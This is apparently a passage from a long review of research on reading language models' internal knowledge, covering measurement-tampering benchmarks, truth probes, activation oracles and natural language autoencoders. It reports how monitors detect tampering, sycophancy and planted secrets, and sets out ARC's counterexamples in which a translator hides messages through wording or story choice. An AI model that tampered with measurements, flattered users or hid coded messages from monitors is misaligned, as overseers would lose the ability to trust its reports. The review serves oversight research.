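*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, imitates the SmartVault in its main dataset. The vault is a list in a short Python program, and the diamond is an object in the list. Code for a "protector" and a "robber" then alters the vault. Three measurements check the result: the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one example, the robber removes the diamond but leaves an equally hard rock, and other code has rewritten the functions that report the shine and the description, so all three measurements still indicate a diamond.

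The predictor, a code model with 350 million parameters, learned to predict the measurements. Its training data contained 5,000 trusted programs, in which no action could fake the measurements, and 20,000 untrusted ones, of which 10% were successful fakes. The researchers then looked for a readout that could separate real diamonds from fakes, without using the true labels for any untrusted program.

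Their best method used cases where the measurements disagreed, which probably meant somebody had tampered with them. The researchers trained a probe to distinguish these cases from trusted ones, then applied it to cases where all the measurements indicated a diamond. It ranked a real diamond above a fake one 93% of the time. Another probe, trained only to distinguish trusted programs from untrusted ones in which every measurement was positive, did so 91% of the time. The researchers could also choose a cut-off without labels by fitting two bell curves to the scores. They aimed to let 5% of fakes through, and the two probes let through 3.8% and 3.5%.

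The results were worse on the other three datasets:

| Dataset | Predictor | How a fake arises | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Codegen, 350 million parameters | Code falsifies the measurements | Four methods beat simple baselines |
| Generated stories | Pythia, 1.4 billion | An AI in a story deceives its auditor | The clumsy-tampering probe does best but is far from perfect |
| Text properties | MPT, 7 billion | Unrelated edits imitate the edit being checked for | The same probe beats simple baselines but not a probe with true labels |
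| Function correctness | Codegen, 2 billion | Faulty code passes its tests | No method beats simple baselines |

In the stories, some probes trained only on the trusted cases did worse than chance because they tended to score fakes above real successes. Training on trusted cases is the builder's first proposal in ARC's game, and here it failed on an actual network. However, the dataset was small, with fewer than 4,000 training examples.

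The success with the diamonds depended on visible traces left by failed tampering attempts. Failed attempts leave no such traces in the last two datasets, and Roger and colleagues are unsure whether those datasets are unrealistic or the methods are weak. They also used fixed examples, whereas ARC's planner might search for tampering that the probe would miss.

### Truth probes in newer models

Probes for plain facts have become more reliable as language models have improved. Early probes trained on statements such as "Paris is in France" often misjudged statements containing "not". *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested whether probes could handle such negation on six topics. Probes on Llama-2-7B failed on all six. Probes on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded on four, those on Llama-3.1-70B on five, and those on the 70B version trained to follow instructions on all six.

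The choice of layer still matters. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple facts were almost perfect on plain statements from layer 4 onwards. But in layers 4 to 10 they got negated statements almost exactly backwards, with an AUROC near 0. Tests on plain statements alone would not have revealed this error, which disappeared in the middle layers.

Another weakness is that a probe whose only options are "true" and "false" has to pick one. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) found that such probes often confidently classified statements as true or false when they were neither. Probes trained with "neither" as a third option did considerably better.

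Deception is a harder test. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct using five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts about fiction, and ethics. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. They then collected cases of sycophancy, in which the model gave one answer to a science question when asked plainly and a different one to agree with a user who claimed expertise. The probes could barely detect these lies, with an AUROC of about 0.55.

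Training the model to be a chat assistant seems to have made this worse. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of statement, leaving out ethics, scored 0.74 on sycophancy in the original 70B model and 0.62 in the chat version. Results from the quirky models had suggested that a probe trained on truthful cases would keep working when a model became untruthful. That mostly did not hold for sycophancy, which arises from ordinary training instead of a planted rule.

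The probes also scored about 0.55 on a test designed to separate truth from what the user expects. The prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user would then expect false statements, so the researchers counted true ones as lies. A probe that followed literal truth should score close to 0, and one that followed the user's expectations close to 1, so these probes did neither consistently.

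A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction for truthfulness exists, and that narrower training fails to find it. But this probe must class true statements as lies to do well on the pretence test, so it tracks something closer to honesty in a given conversation than to the state of the world. Training it also required labelled examples of each kind of deception, which the SmartVault's owner would not have for a trick she cannot recognise.

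There is little evidence that models use the general direction either. When the researchers pushed the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model along it, the model's preference for correct answers over wrong ones fell slightly. Pushing them along most of the directions specific to one kind of truth raised that preference slightly. In Chalmers's terms, the general direction meets the information condition but has not been shown to meet the use condition.

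### Elicitation without labels since CCS

Newer methods are also meant to work without labels. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested several on Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The methods included CCS, PCA, and a prompting method that repeatedly feeds a model's answers back to it as examples. For comparison, the researchers used labels to train a probe on an easy task, judging which of two numbers is larger, and applied it to harder tasks.

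Prominent features other than truth still misled most of the methods. When a character in the prompt agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation had less effect, and a change of tense had almost none. When the task was to identify which political statements were factually correct, all but one type of method gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. Farquhar and colleagues' 2023 criticism of CCS has therefore held for newer models and a wider range of methods. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) had proposed grouping similar activations and normalising each group separately so that prominent distractions cancel out. Canavan and colleagues tried this and did not think it changed their conclusions.

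Unbalanced training data also hurt performance. In a test of whether methods could spot malicious computer commands, either 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, as might be the case in practice. Only the probe trained on comparing numbers got an AUROC above 0.75, reaching 0.87 on the 70B model but 0.67 on the 8B one. The shortage of malicious examples did not affect this probe because its training data came from a different task.

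However, training on easy cases has not proved dependable in general. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) describes an unresolved disagreement about performance on hard questions. Some researchers found that easy training data worked almost as well as hard data, while others found that hard data worked better. When Canavan and colleagues mixed maths problems with political opinions that have no correct answer, all the methods assigned about as much confidence to the opinions as to the maths. They warn that in real use, without correct labels, such failures could go unnoticed until they caused serious harm.

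### How a human simulator would have scored

A high score in these experiments is evidence for direct translation only if a human simulator would have scored lower. In the quirky models, a readout that predicted Bob's answers would have failed. But people know the answers to all the test questions, including the hard ones, so a readout that predicted what a well-informed person would say could have passed. The 75% result is therefore good evidence that probes can do more than copy a model's output, but not that they avoid simulating people.

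The diamond dataset is a better test, because a readout that only predicted the measurements could not tell real diamonds from fakes. But a readout that simulated a careful programmer reading the code could. Roger and colleagues expected this problem in large models, where a question about the diamond might elicit "humans think there is a diamond" instead of "there is a diamond". This is one reason they trained small models on measurements instead of prompting large ones. When they replaced the Python keywords and common names with arbitrary letters, the results hardly changed, so the 350-million-parameter model was probably not imitating a programmer, though a larger model that understands programmers well might.

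The experiments with Alice's opinions and with sycophantic characters are the most direct evidence that simulation is a real risk. Probes trained without labels often tracked what somebody in the prompt believed. Probes trained with correct labels worked well in all of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, but ELK concerns cases where nobody can supply correct labels.

One experiment in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) comes closer to those cases. It used a collection of blogs that records each blogger's gender, which pretrained language models can guess from the text much better than people can. The researchers therefore knew the correct answers, while ordinary raters often did not. Prompting the models with the raters' labels did not bring out the models' full ability. A method called internal coherence maximisation did better by searching for labels that were logically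 consistent and that the model could predict from one another. The search must have found something other than a simulation of the raters, since that would have repeated their mistakes.

The search used the model's predictions of text, not its activations, and gender is a concept that people and language models already share. The same method did no better than chance when the researchers defined a "better" poem as one that mentioned the sun, because the model did not connect a poem's quality with the sun. ARC's hardest cases involve facts for which people have no concept, such as an unknown property of transistors. There is no particular reason to expect a search for whatever is most coherent to the model to find those facts.

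## Language models trained to answer questions about activations

Each new question usually requires a new probe and new labelled examples to train it. To avoid this, researchers have been building translators out of language models since 2024. Language models can already understand questions and phrase answers, but they must learn to read another model's activations.

### Inserting activations without training

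A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it keeps a list of numbers, called an activation, and updates it at every layer. A copy of the model uses lists of the same length, so researchers can take an activation from one prompt and insert it into the copy as it processes another.

*Patchscopes* (2024) turned this idea into a general framework. The experimenter chooses the prompt, token position, model and layer to take an activation from, then makes the same four choices for where to insert it. For example, she can record the activation for "Italy" and insert it into the blank in "The official currency of ___". If the activation carries enough information about Italy, the model should continue with "the euro". SelfIE, another method from 2024, also inserts activations into a copy of the model, which then describes them in words.

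Neither method trains the copy, and both are often brittle. The copy's early layers learned to process the numbers that represent ordinary words, and activations from a middle layer are quite different from those numbers.

### How training makes a translator

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained copies of several language models to read activations and answer a wide range of questions about them. Their procedure has four steps:

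1. Run the target model on a text and record its activations at one layer, for one or more tokens.
2. Write a prompt for the second model. It starts with the layer's number, continues with one placeholder for each recorded activation, and ends with a question. For a film review, the prompt might be "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", where the first three question marks are placeholders.
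3. Run the second model on this prompt, and after an early layer add each recorded activation to the numbers at its placeholder.
4. Adjust the second model's weights to make the known answer more probable.

The target model stays the same throughout. In most of the experiments the second model's original weights did too, because the researchers trained only a small set of extra weights added to it. Step 3 uses this formula:

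r′ = r + ‖r‖ · h/‖h‖

Here, h is the activation recorded from the target, and r is the second model's own activation at the placeholder. Each activation is a list of numbers that can be treated as an arrow in space, and the bars denote the arrow's length. Dividing h by its length gives an arrow of length 1 in the same direction, and multiplying by ‖r‖ makes it as long as r. The second model then continues its computation with r′ in place of r.

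Suppose activations had only two numbers, with r = (3, 4) and h = (−80, 60). Their lengths are 5 and 100. Dividing h by 100 gives (−0.8, 0.6), multiplying by 5 gives (−4, 3), and adding r gives r′ = (−1, 7). If h were ten times as long, r′ would be the same, so the translator receives the direction of the target's activation but not its length. This lets one translator accept activations from different layers, which can differ greatly in length. Adding the rescaled h to r, instead of replacing r, also kept training stable. When Karvonen and colleagues tried replacement at the same layer, the activations there grew 100,000 times longer during training.

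### LatentQA: questions about hidden instructions

Training a translator requires questions about activations, paired with correct answers, but nobody knows what most activations mean. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2026; first posted in December 2024) got around this by giving the target model instructions that the translator could not see.

Suppose the instruction is to talk like a pirate, and a user asks what colour the sky is. The target replies in pirate slang. The researchers record the activations for the user's question and train the translator to answer "How will the assistant speak?" with "Like a pirate". The user's question doesn't mention pirates, but the activations for each token also carry information from earlier tokens, including the instruction. Some training examples also included the activations for the instruction itself. If all of them had, the translator could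 have learned only to copy out the instruction's words.

OpenAI's model o1-preview wrote the instructions, the dialogues, and the questions and answers. The dataset had 16,732 items: 4,670 goals, 3,359 personas and 8,703 pieces of information for the target to use. The main translator was a copy of its target, Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

In one test, the target pretended to be one of 25 scientists, none of whom appeared in the translator's training data. The translator received only activations from the user's side of the conversation and had to name the scientist's most famous discovery. GPT-4 then used the translator's answer to pick a scientist from the list. This identified the right scientist 92% of the time with the 8-billion-parameter model, 88% with a 3-billion one and 12% with a 1-billion one. In the main comparison, it beat GPT-4 reading the whole conversation by 18.7 percentage points,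 and SelfIE by 77.3. In one conversation, the target played Claude Shannon and hinted that he was a codebreaker. The text could also have described Alan Turing, but the translator's answer pointed to Shannon.

The translator also answered factual questions about a subject using the target's activations for the subject's name. It gave the right currency for a country 86.9% of the time and the right sport for an athlete 90.4% of the time, compared with 24.3% and 28.9% for Patchscopes. It beat linear probes on five of six kinds of question. But a translator that recovers the name "Italy" can supply "the euro" from its own training, so these scores don't show that the target's activations contained the currency.

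Pan and colleagues also used the translator to change the target. They chose an answer, such as one saying that the target was an unbiased person, and trained the target until its activations made the translator more likely to give that answer. The target then preferred the stereotyped sentence in 60.9% of pairs, down from 64.3%. After similar training with a different answer, the target mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge when asked about the colour of the sky. These results are some evidence that the translator reads features the target uses, as Chalmers's use condition requires. Demski's prize-winning proposal to ARC relied on a similar test.

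### Activation oracles: a million mixed examples

Karvonen and colleagues call their translators activation oracles. They suspected that LatentQA's training data were too narrow for a general-purpose translator, so they combined 64,000 of its examples with two other kinds:

| Task | Examples | Typical question |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the effect of a hidden instruction | 64,000 | "What is the assistant's tone?" |
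| Classify a text | 336,000 | "Is this statement true?" |
| Predict the text before or after the activations | 600,000 | "Can you predict the next 10 tokens?" |

Researchers can make training examples for predicting nearby text from any collection of documents, because nobody has to write labels. Training the oracle for an 8-billion-parameter model took only about 10 hours on a single H100 processor.

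More varied training data generally helped. The full mixture of data did best on 10 of the 12 combinations of model and test. In another experiment, which kept the total at 400,000 examples, replacing some of the questions with text prediction improved most of the scores, so the gains did not come from quantity alone.

Several tests used a fine-tuned target, which is a model trained further on a specific task. The oracle was trained only on the original model's activations but tested on what the fine-tuned copy had learned. In PersonaQA, the researchers fine-tuned the target on biographies of 100 invented people, then gave the oracle activations from a sentence containing only a person's name. The oracle had to name details such as the person's favourite food or sport. For the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without oracle training to 14% with the full training mixture. Accuracy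 reached 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5, but the choice of training data made no clear difference for that model.

Low scores on this test are hard to interpret because the targets themselves could not reliably answer questions about the facts. They answered more than 80% of questions correctly when the wording resembled their training data, but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions about the same facts.

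In another test, the oracle read the difference between the activations of an original model and a copy trained to give bad advice. The prompt was a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. An auditing system could usually identify the general subject of the bad advice, such as finance, from the oracle's descriptions. Its performance matched that of a specialised method that needed separate tuning for each task.

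### The secret-word task

The clearest test of these translators resembles the party game Taboo. Karvonen and colleagues took it from Cywiński and colleagues (2025). Researchers make 20 copies of a chat model and assign each a word, such as "gold", "moon" or "cloud". They fine-tune each copy to help a user guess its word without writing it. The word doesn't appear in the training conversations either, so the copy has to infer it from the hints it learns to give. Ordinary chat makes up 90% of the training data, to reduce the risk that the secret word becomes unnaturally obvious in every activation.

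The researchers then give a copy the prompt "This is a demand, not a request. What is the word?", and the copy replies without revealing the secret. They record the copy's activations for that prompt, insert them into the oracle's prompt, and ask the oracle, "What is the secret word in this text?" The oracle's answer is correct only if it names the word.

The oracle for Gemma-2-9B was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examined the model's internals. Always guessing the same word from the list would be right 5% of the time. In a related task, the target received an encoded instruction and obeyed it without revealing it. The oracle recovered the instruction in 59% of cases, compared with 52% for the best earlier internal method. But the researchers could do better without looking inside the target, by having it complete a text that began with words like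 "The secret is".

The secret-word task is a clean test because the oracle can get the answer only from the target's internal knowledge. The prompt contains neither the word nor a hint, so the oracle can't find the answer by recovering the prompt from the activations. It was trained only on the original model, so it cannot have memorised which word belongs to which copy. A person who read the exchange would not know the word, so a human simulator would fail. Unlike the quirky models' questions, this task therefore separates reading the target from predicting what a person would say.

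The answer is also an exact word, so nobody has to grade it. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) uses the task to study confidence scores partly for this reason. Its four oracles were right on 17% to 65% of samples. The word also meets an important part of ARC's standard for knowledge, since the target's hints depend on it.

A wrong answer doesn't show that the word is absent from the activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes the information an activation represents from what an oracle can put into words, and describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. The researchers deliberately planted the secret, a common word that the oracle already understands, so a right answer doesn't show that an oracle could report an unfamiliar concept or something a model learned in ordinary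 training.

### Vague answers on safety tasks

In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tested the released oracles for Qwen3 models in more realistic settings. They mostly asked the oracles about activations from the target's written reasoning on maths and logic problems. In one sample, a language model judge classed 49.4% of the answers as vague or generic. For example, the oracle's answers often described the target as uncertain about its calculations, a claim that is hard to disprove and would fit almost any maths problem.

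More specific answers were often wrong. When the target was solving a problem about arranging plates in a circle, the oracle's answer was about arranging the letters in "BANANA". When the target was solving a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, the answer mentioned fish in a pond and eggs laid by hens. Karvonen and colleagues had already warned that their oracles often guess because they aren't trained to express uncertainty.

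The researchers also designed tasks that an oracle could not solve by text inversion, that is, by recovering the words near an activation and answering from them. In one task, the oracle had to predict the answer the target was about to give to an arithmetic problem. It repeatedly gave the same few numbers, such as 10 and 12, for problems whose answers ranged from −8,369 to 2,408. Some of these failures might have occurred because the target had not worked out the longer problems in advance, but the oracle also failed on 1 + 1.

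Another task was to detect sycophantic replies, in which the target had changed its answer to suit a user's stated preference and then justified the new answer without mentioning the user. Given activations from the whole reply, the oracle distinguished these cases from honest ones with an AUROC of only 0.60. A probe trained on the same activations scored 0.77, but that score was probably inflated because the researchers tested the probe on its own training examples.

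In a third task, the target worked on either a complete problem or one that lacked a necessary fact. The researchers made the target write identical words in both cases, so that only the earlier context differed. In 53 of 54 pairs, the oracle gave the same verdict for both versions on whether information was missing, and it never identified the missing fact.

Oracles did somewhat better at explaining why the target was about to abandon a line of reasoning. They gave a correct and specific answer for about 10% of 2,300 such moments, and for about 5% they did so when another model could not have answered from the preceding text. The researchers then edited the earlier reasoning in 15 cases so that the target changed course for a different reason. The oracle's answer changed to the new reason in eight cases, but each time it repeated a keyword from the text just before the activations.

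The oracle had some successes. It picked the right reason from four options 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a model that saw only the words, though there were only 15 questions. It also detected when the researchers pushed the target's activations slightly towards a "pirate" direction, before the target's writing changed. Jakkli and colleagues point out that fine-tuning a model to keep a secret may have a similar effect. If so, good results on secret words may not carry over to subtler knowledge.

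The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, concludes that the results count against the released oracles as general safety tools, "though the limitations look fixable".

### Better training questions and AObench

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, including Karvonen and Nanda, tried to fix some of these problems in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026). They thought the LatentQA questions encouraged vagueness and guessing, because many were about details of a complicated prompt that might be hard to retrieve from the activations.

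Their new questions came from the target's reasoning. A language model divided a piece of reasoning into two parts and wrote a question about the second. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the target's activations on that text. The oracle received these activations, and the correct answer came from the second part.

The researchers also used text written by the target, instead of web pages, for the text-prediction examples. They supplied activations from five neighbouring layers instead of one, and doubled the strength of the inserted activation by doubling the second term of the insertion formula.

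Bauer and colleagues built AObench, a suite of 11 tests, to measure the results. It includes the secret-word task, sycophancy, missing information, arithmetic, and checks for vague or unsupported answers. One test takes identical words from different contexts and checks whether the oracle's answers differ, as they should if it uses more than the words themselves.

The average score, adjusted for chance, rose from 0.244 with the original recipe to 0.435 with all the changes. The new questions alone raised it to 0.310, and the target's own text alone to 0.274. Unsupported claims initially became more common, apparently because the new questions taught the oracle to be specific, but the score for avoiding them then rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. The specificity score rose from 0.076 to 0.205.

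Bauer and colleagues nevertheless call the capability improvements "marginal" and say the main benefit is that the oracle is easier to use. The near-doubling of the AObench score is consistent with this, because the suite rewards clear, relevant answers as well as the ability to extract difficult information. Oracles they trained for particular tasks could match linear probes but never clearly beat them. Early on, they trained a model that received the preceding text instead of the activations, and it performed about as well as the oracle. They did not consider that single run strong evidence, but if the result held up, oracles would offer little advantage for monitoring a model whose text is available.

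They also disputed the poor result on sycophancy. Qwen-based oracles tend to answer "no" to everything, so their accuracy looks no better than chance even if they assign a higher probability to "yes" when it is correct. On a similar task, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUROC of 0.83. This bias toward "no" may not fully explain the disagreement, because Jakkli and colleagues also reported an AUROC. It would if they calculated their AUROC from the oracle's yes-or-no answers instead of its probabilities.

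Some earlier failures may have come from giving the oracle too few activations. Asked why the target model was about to change course, the original oracle scored an average of 1.26 out of 5 when given one token's activation and 2.10 when given activations from the last 50 tokens. The target model scored below 2.10 when it answered the same question from the full text.

### Reading a different model

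The oracles described so far are copies of the models they read. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) uses one language model to read activations from others, which may have different architectures and numbers of activations. This could allow a small model to read a larger one.

The reading model needs an adapter, a small network that converts a target's activation into a series of artificial "words" that the reading model can process. In the first stage of training, the adapter learns to produce words that let the fixed reading model reconstruct the target's input text. In the second stage, the researchers train the adapter and a small set of extra weights in the reading model on about 950,000 questions and answers. They can then use the same reading model for a new target by training only a new adapter.

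They compared methods by how close the answers were in meaning to the correct ones, using a measure called BERTScore on which higher is better:

| Method | Reading Qwen3-4B | Reading Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Universal Activation Verbalizer, read by Qwen3-4B | 0.344 | 0.369 |
| The same, training only a new adapter | 0.347 | 0.346 |
| Universal Activation Verbalizer, read by Llama-3.1-8B | not tested | 0.379 |
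| LatentQA | 0.327 | 0.370 |
| Activation Oracle | 0.234 | 0.362 |
| Patchscopes | −0.190 | −0.147 |
| SelfIE | −0.199 | −0.136 |

Reading a different model therefore lowers accuracy only slightly on these questions. To check whether the activations mattered, the researchers removed the adapter's output and kept the trained reading model. The reading model still did fairly well on classification, where it could rely on patterns in the questions, but did much worse on facts and summaries.

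However, all the questions concerned the content of input texts of at most 64 tokens, and the first stage of training teaches the adapter to recover those texts. The scores show that one model can extract another's input from its activations, but they provide little evidence about conclusions the target reached without writing them down.

ARC proposed penalizing translators that work with many predictors. The shared reading model might not incur this penalty, because it needs a separate adapter for each layer of each target.

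### Easy questions in training, hard questions in use

Activation oracles closely follow the builder's first proposal in ARC's game, which is to train on easy questions and hope for honest answers to hard ones. Their training data have the weakness that ARC described. For the LatentQA examples, o1-preview wrote the answers from the text of the dialogue and its hidden instruction, so a translator could do well by recovering that text from the activations and predicting what o1-preview would write about it. Such a translator would be a human simulator with a language model in place of the human.

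No reader of the text could have named the secret word, so the secret-word results show that training did not produce only this kind of simulator. The results are therefore better evidence for the optimists' side than most of the probe experiments. But an oracle that is right 21% or even 65% of the time is far from the reliable translator ARC wanted. The task also avoids ARC's main difficulty, which is that the predictor may use concepts that neither people nor the translator have. Here the oracle is a copy of the original target, so the two start with the same concepts.

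Bauer and colleagues wrote questions whose labels come from the target's later reasoning, so people don't need to know the answers in advance. This could supply labels for questions too hard for people to answer, but only about things the target eventually writes. For example, a predictor that forecasts convincing fake footage may never write that the footage is fake.

A model trained to answer questions about activations may also report more than the target model represents. Anthropic's summary of the Activation Oracles work gives the example of a target that represents several facts about a user but not the conclusion that the user is Irish. An oracle might infer that conclusion from the facts and report it. The SmartVault's owner might welcome a correct inference from any source, but it would mislead an auditor who wanted to know what the target itself represented.

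The newest results on generalising from easy questions come from *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), which uses a related design. The target model is given a second role, the observer, which answers questions about the model's behaviour in its usual role as an assistant. The observer sees the conversation and shares the assistant's weights and activations. The researchers first trained the observer on ordinary questions, such as what the assistant would do next or which hidden style instruction it was following. They then tested whether the observer could detect lying, sycophancy and cheating on coding tasks, among other things.

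The observer's average AUROC was 0.907, compared with 0.828 for an outside model reading the transcript and 0.796 for an activation oracle. Two larger models trained on the same data without access to the target's internals scored 0.684 and 0.647. This suggests that internal access helped, and that training on harmless questions can carry over to detecting some kinds of misconduct. When the methods could reason before answering, the observer's advantage was smaller, and it only roughly matched the best transcript monitor.

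In all these experiments, researchers could check the answers to the hard questions, and they often used these checks to decide how to run the translator. Torrielli and colleagues found that their oracle for Qwen3.6-27B named the secret word 41% of the time when given activations from three-quarters of the way through the target's layers, but only 6% when given activations from halfway. They chose the layer by comparing the oracle's answers with the known words. Someone asking about a fact nobody can check would have to choose a layer without that comparison.

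## Scoring a description by rebuilding the activation from it

Supervised translators learn from questions whose answers people already know. The largest group of winners in the Alignment Research Center's 2022 contest proposed a reward that doesn't require known answers. A second model uses the translator's answers to perform some task, and the translator's reward increases with how much its answers help. In the most common version, the task is to guess the predictor's activations.

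A human simulator can earn a reward for varied answers by varying them at random, but random answers would seem to be of little use to a second model that has to rebuild the activations from them. If the predictor represents a theft, the answer "the diamond is gone" narrows down the possible activations, while "the diamond is safe" suggests the wrong ones. A simulator could still use the activations as its source of randomness, which would make its answers depend on them, but recovering the activations from those answers might take an enormous amount of computation. ARC therefore found the proposal most plausible when the second model has limited computing power.

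### Two ways to hide a message

ARC's first counterexample is simple steganography. "The diamond is gone" and "the diamond isn't there any more" mean the same thing, so the choice between them can carry one bit of information. A human simulator that gave 100 answers, each with two possible wordings, could pass on 100 bits about the activations while every answer stated what a person would believe.

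It could also answer "yes" or "no" according to a code when asked questions that people cannot answer. Coded answers can carry more information than true ones. If the true answer to a question is "no" 99% of the time, an honest answer carries an average of 0.08 bits, while a coded one can carry a full bit. ARC thought such channels were essentially always available, so a proposal that failed because of them could earn only an honourable mention.

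Many entrants tried to close these channels. Some removed differences in wording or limited the translator to a few possible answers. Others required its answers to be consistent with one another, so it could not make up each one separately.

The second counterexample defeats these fixes. The translator picks a complete, consistent story that a person would consider possible given the footage, and it encodes its message in which story it picks. For example, the footage doesn't show what is happening on the far side of the Moon, so the translator can use its answers about the Moon as a code. Leaving out irrelevant questions would solve that, but whenever tampering is possible, the footage also leaves many relevant facts open, including whether anybody tampered with the camera. The translator might answer that question in whichever way best transmits its message.

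ARC did not know whether a translator could do this efficiently in general. It thought that assuming so was a substantial extra step, so it awarded prizes to proposals that failed only for this reason.

### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic published a working method of the same form in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026). They trained two models together, which form a natural language autoencoder (NLA). The verbalizer (AV) receives an activation h and writes a description z. The reconstructor (AR) receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Slava Chalnev independently developed a very similar method, and Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on the benchmark with a diamond made of code, had proposed a similar design in 2023.

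Both models start as copies of the target. The verbalizer's prompt asks for a description and contains a placeholder, which the researchers replace with the activation. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that the activation came from. It reads the description, and a learned formula converts its own last activation into an estimate of h. Training tries to minimise the average squared distance between the two:

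loss = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

The first of two training stages is a warm start, which is necessary because an untrained copy responds to a raw activation with nonsense. The researchers cut off texts at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to list the features that a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learned to produce these lists from the activations at the cut-off points, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the lists.

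In the second stage, the verbalizer no longer has summaries to copy. It writes several descriptions of each activation, and the reconstructor estimates the activation from each one. Reinforcement learning then makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions like those that led to the closest estimates. A penalty for departing from its earlier style helps keep the descriptions readable. Meanwhile, ordinary gradient descent adjusts the reconstructor to bring its estimates closer to the real activations.

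Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − E‖h − AR(z)‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The score was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for the three Claude models in the study. The descriptions also became more informative on five tests with known answers, although some gains were small. For example, the score for Claude Opus 4.6 on one classification test rose from 83% to 86%.

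### How a false description can score well

The loss measures how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original, not whether the description is true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, illustrate the problem with an activation that occurs on words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately". A description might mention those words and add that the model is deciding to soften bad news. Mentioning the words helps to identify the activation, while the added claim explains what the activation does. The verbalizer could replace that claim with a false explanation without necessarily lowering the score.

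Suppose activations had only two numbers, this one was (0.8, 0.6), and the average squared distance from the mean activation was 0.5. With invented reconstructions, the scores for this one activation might be:

| Description | Reconstruction | Squared error | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apologetic words | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.08 | 0.84 |
| Apologetic words; the model is softening bad news | (0.7, 0.8) | 0.05 | 0.90 |
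| Apologetic words; the model is estimating the reader's social class | (0.6, 0.7) | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| A recipe for soup | (0, 1) | 0.80 | −0.60 |

Both explanations improve the score by the same amount, so training would not favour the true one. The score does penalise the recipe, because it makes the reconstructor produce a completely different activation.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites an experiment in which one NLA was given a warm start on implausible statements and another the usual warm start. After reinforcement learning, the two explained almost the same share of the variance, 0.68 and 0.70, but only 0.7% of the first NLA's claims were plausible, compared with 7.6% of the second's. The choice of warm start therefore affected the plausibility of the claims much more than it affected the reconstruction score.

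A reconstructor can also score well without any description of the model's thinking. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained one to rebuild Qwen3-8B's activations from only the last 12 tokens of the input text, and it explained 0.64 of the variance. A verbalizer could therefore get much of a typical score by quoting the end of the text, a form of text inversion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw their verbalizers occasionally quote the input. The verbalizers could not quote all of it, because descriptions were limited to fewer than 500 tokens and the training texts were longer.

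### Looking for hidden codes

ARC's first counterexample is a practical risk for this method. In some early runs without the warm start, the descriptions became garbled while the reconstruction score went up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that enough training would probably produce a private code even with the warm start, but they have not seen this happen.

To look for a code in the descriptions, the researchers altered them and measured how much worse the reconstructions became. Paraphrasing a description, translating it into French or shuffling its bullet points should destroy a code based on wording or order, but each change lowered the reconstruction score only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Shortening the descriptions to two or three sentences lowered the score much more, as did removing contradictory claims. Those two changes also remove ordinary information,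 so the larger drops are not clear evidence of a code.

These tests address ARC's first counterexample better than its second. If a verbalizer used the name of a particular king to signal something else about a text, the name would survive both paraphrase and translation. One way to look for this kind of code is to use a reconstructor that never trained with the verbalizer. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), an audit of the reconstruction test, therefore distinguishes the original reconstructor's scores from those of an independent one. It also judges each claim in a description separately.

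Denamganaï tried something similar with published NLAs for two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. A program passed a description and each of several accounts of a conversation through a reconstructor, then compared the results to pick out the true account from the false ones. For Qwen's descriptions, Gemma's reconstructor worked about as well as Qwen's own. For Gemma's descriptions, Gemma's own reconstructor did better when the accounts kept their original wording, which suggests that Gemma's describer and reconstructor shared some private conventions. Those conventions did not explain the NLAs' main weakness, because both NLAs were poor at telling true accounts from false ones.

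### Editing a description to change the model

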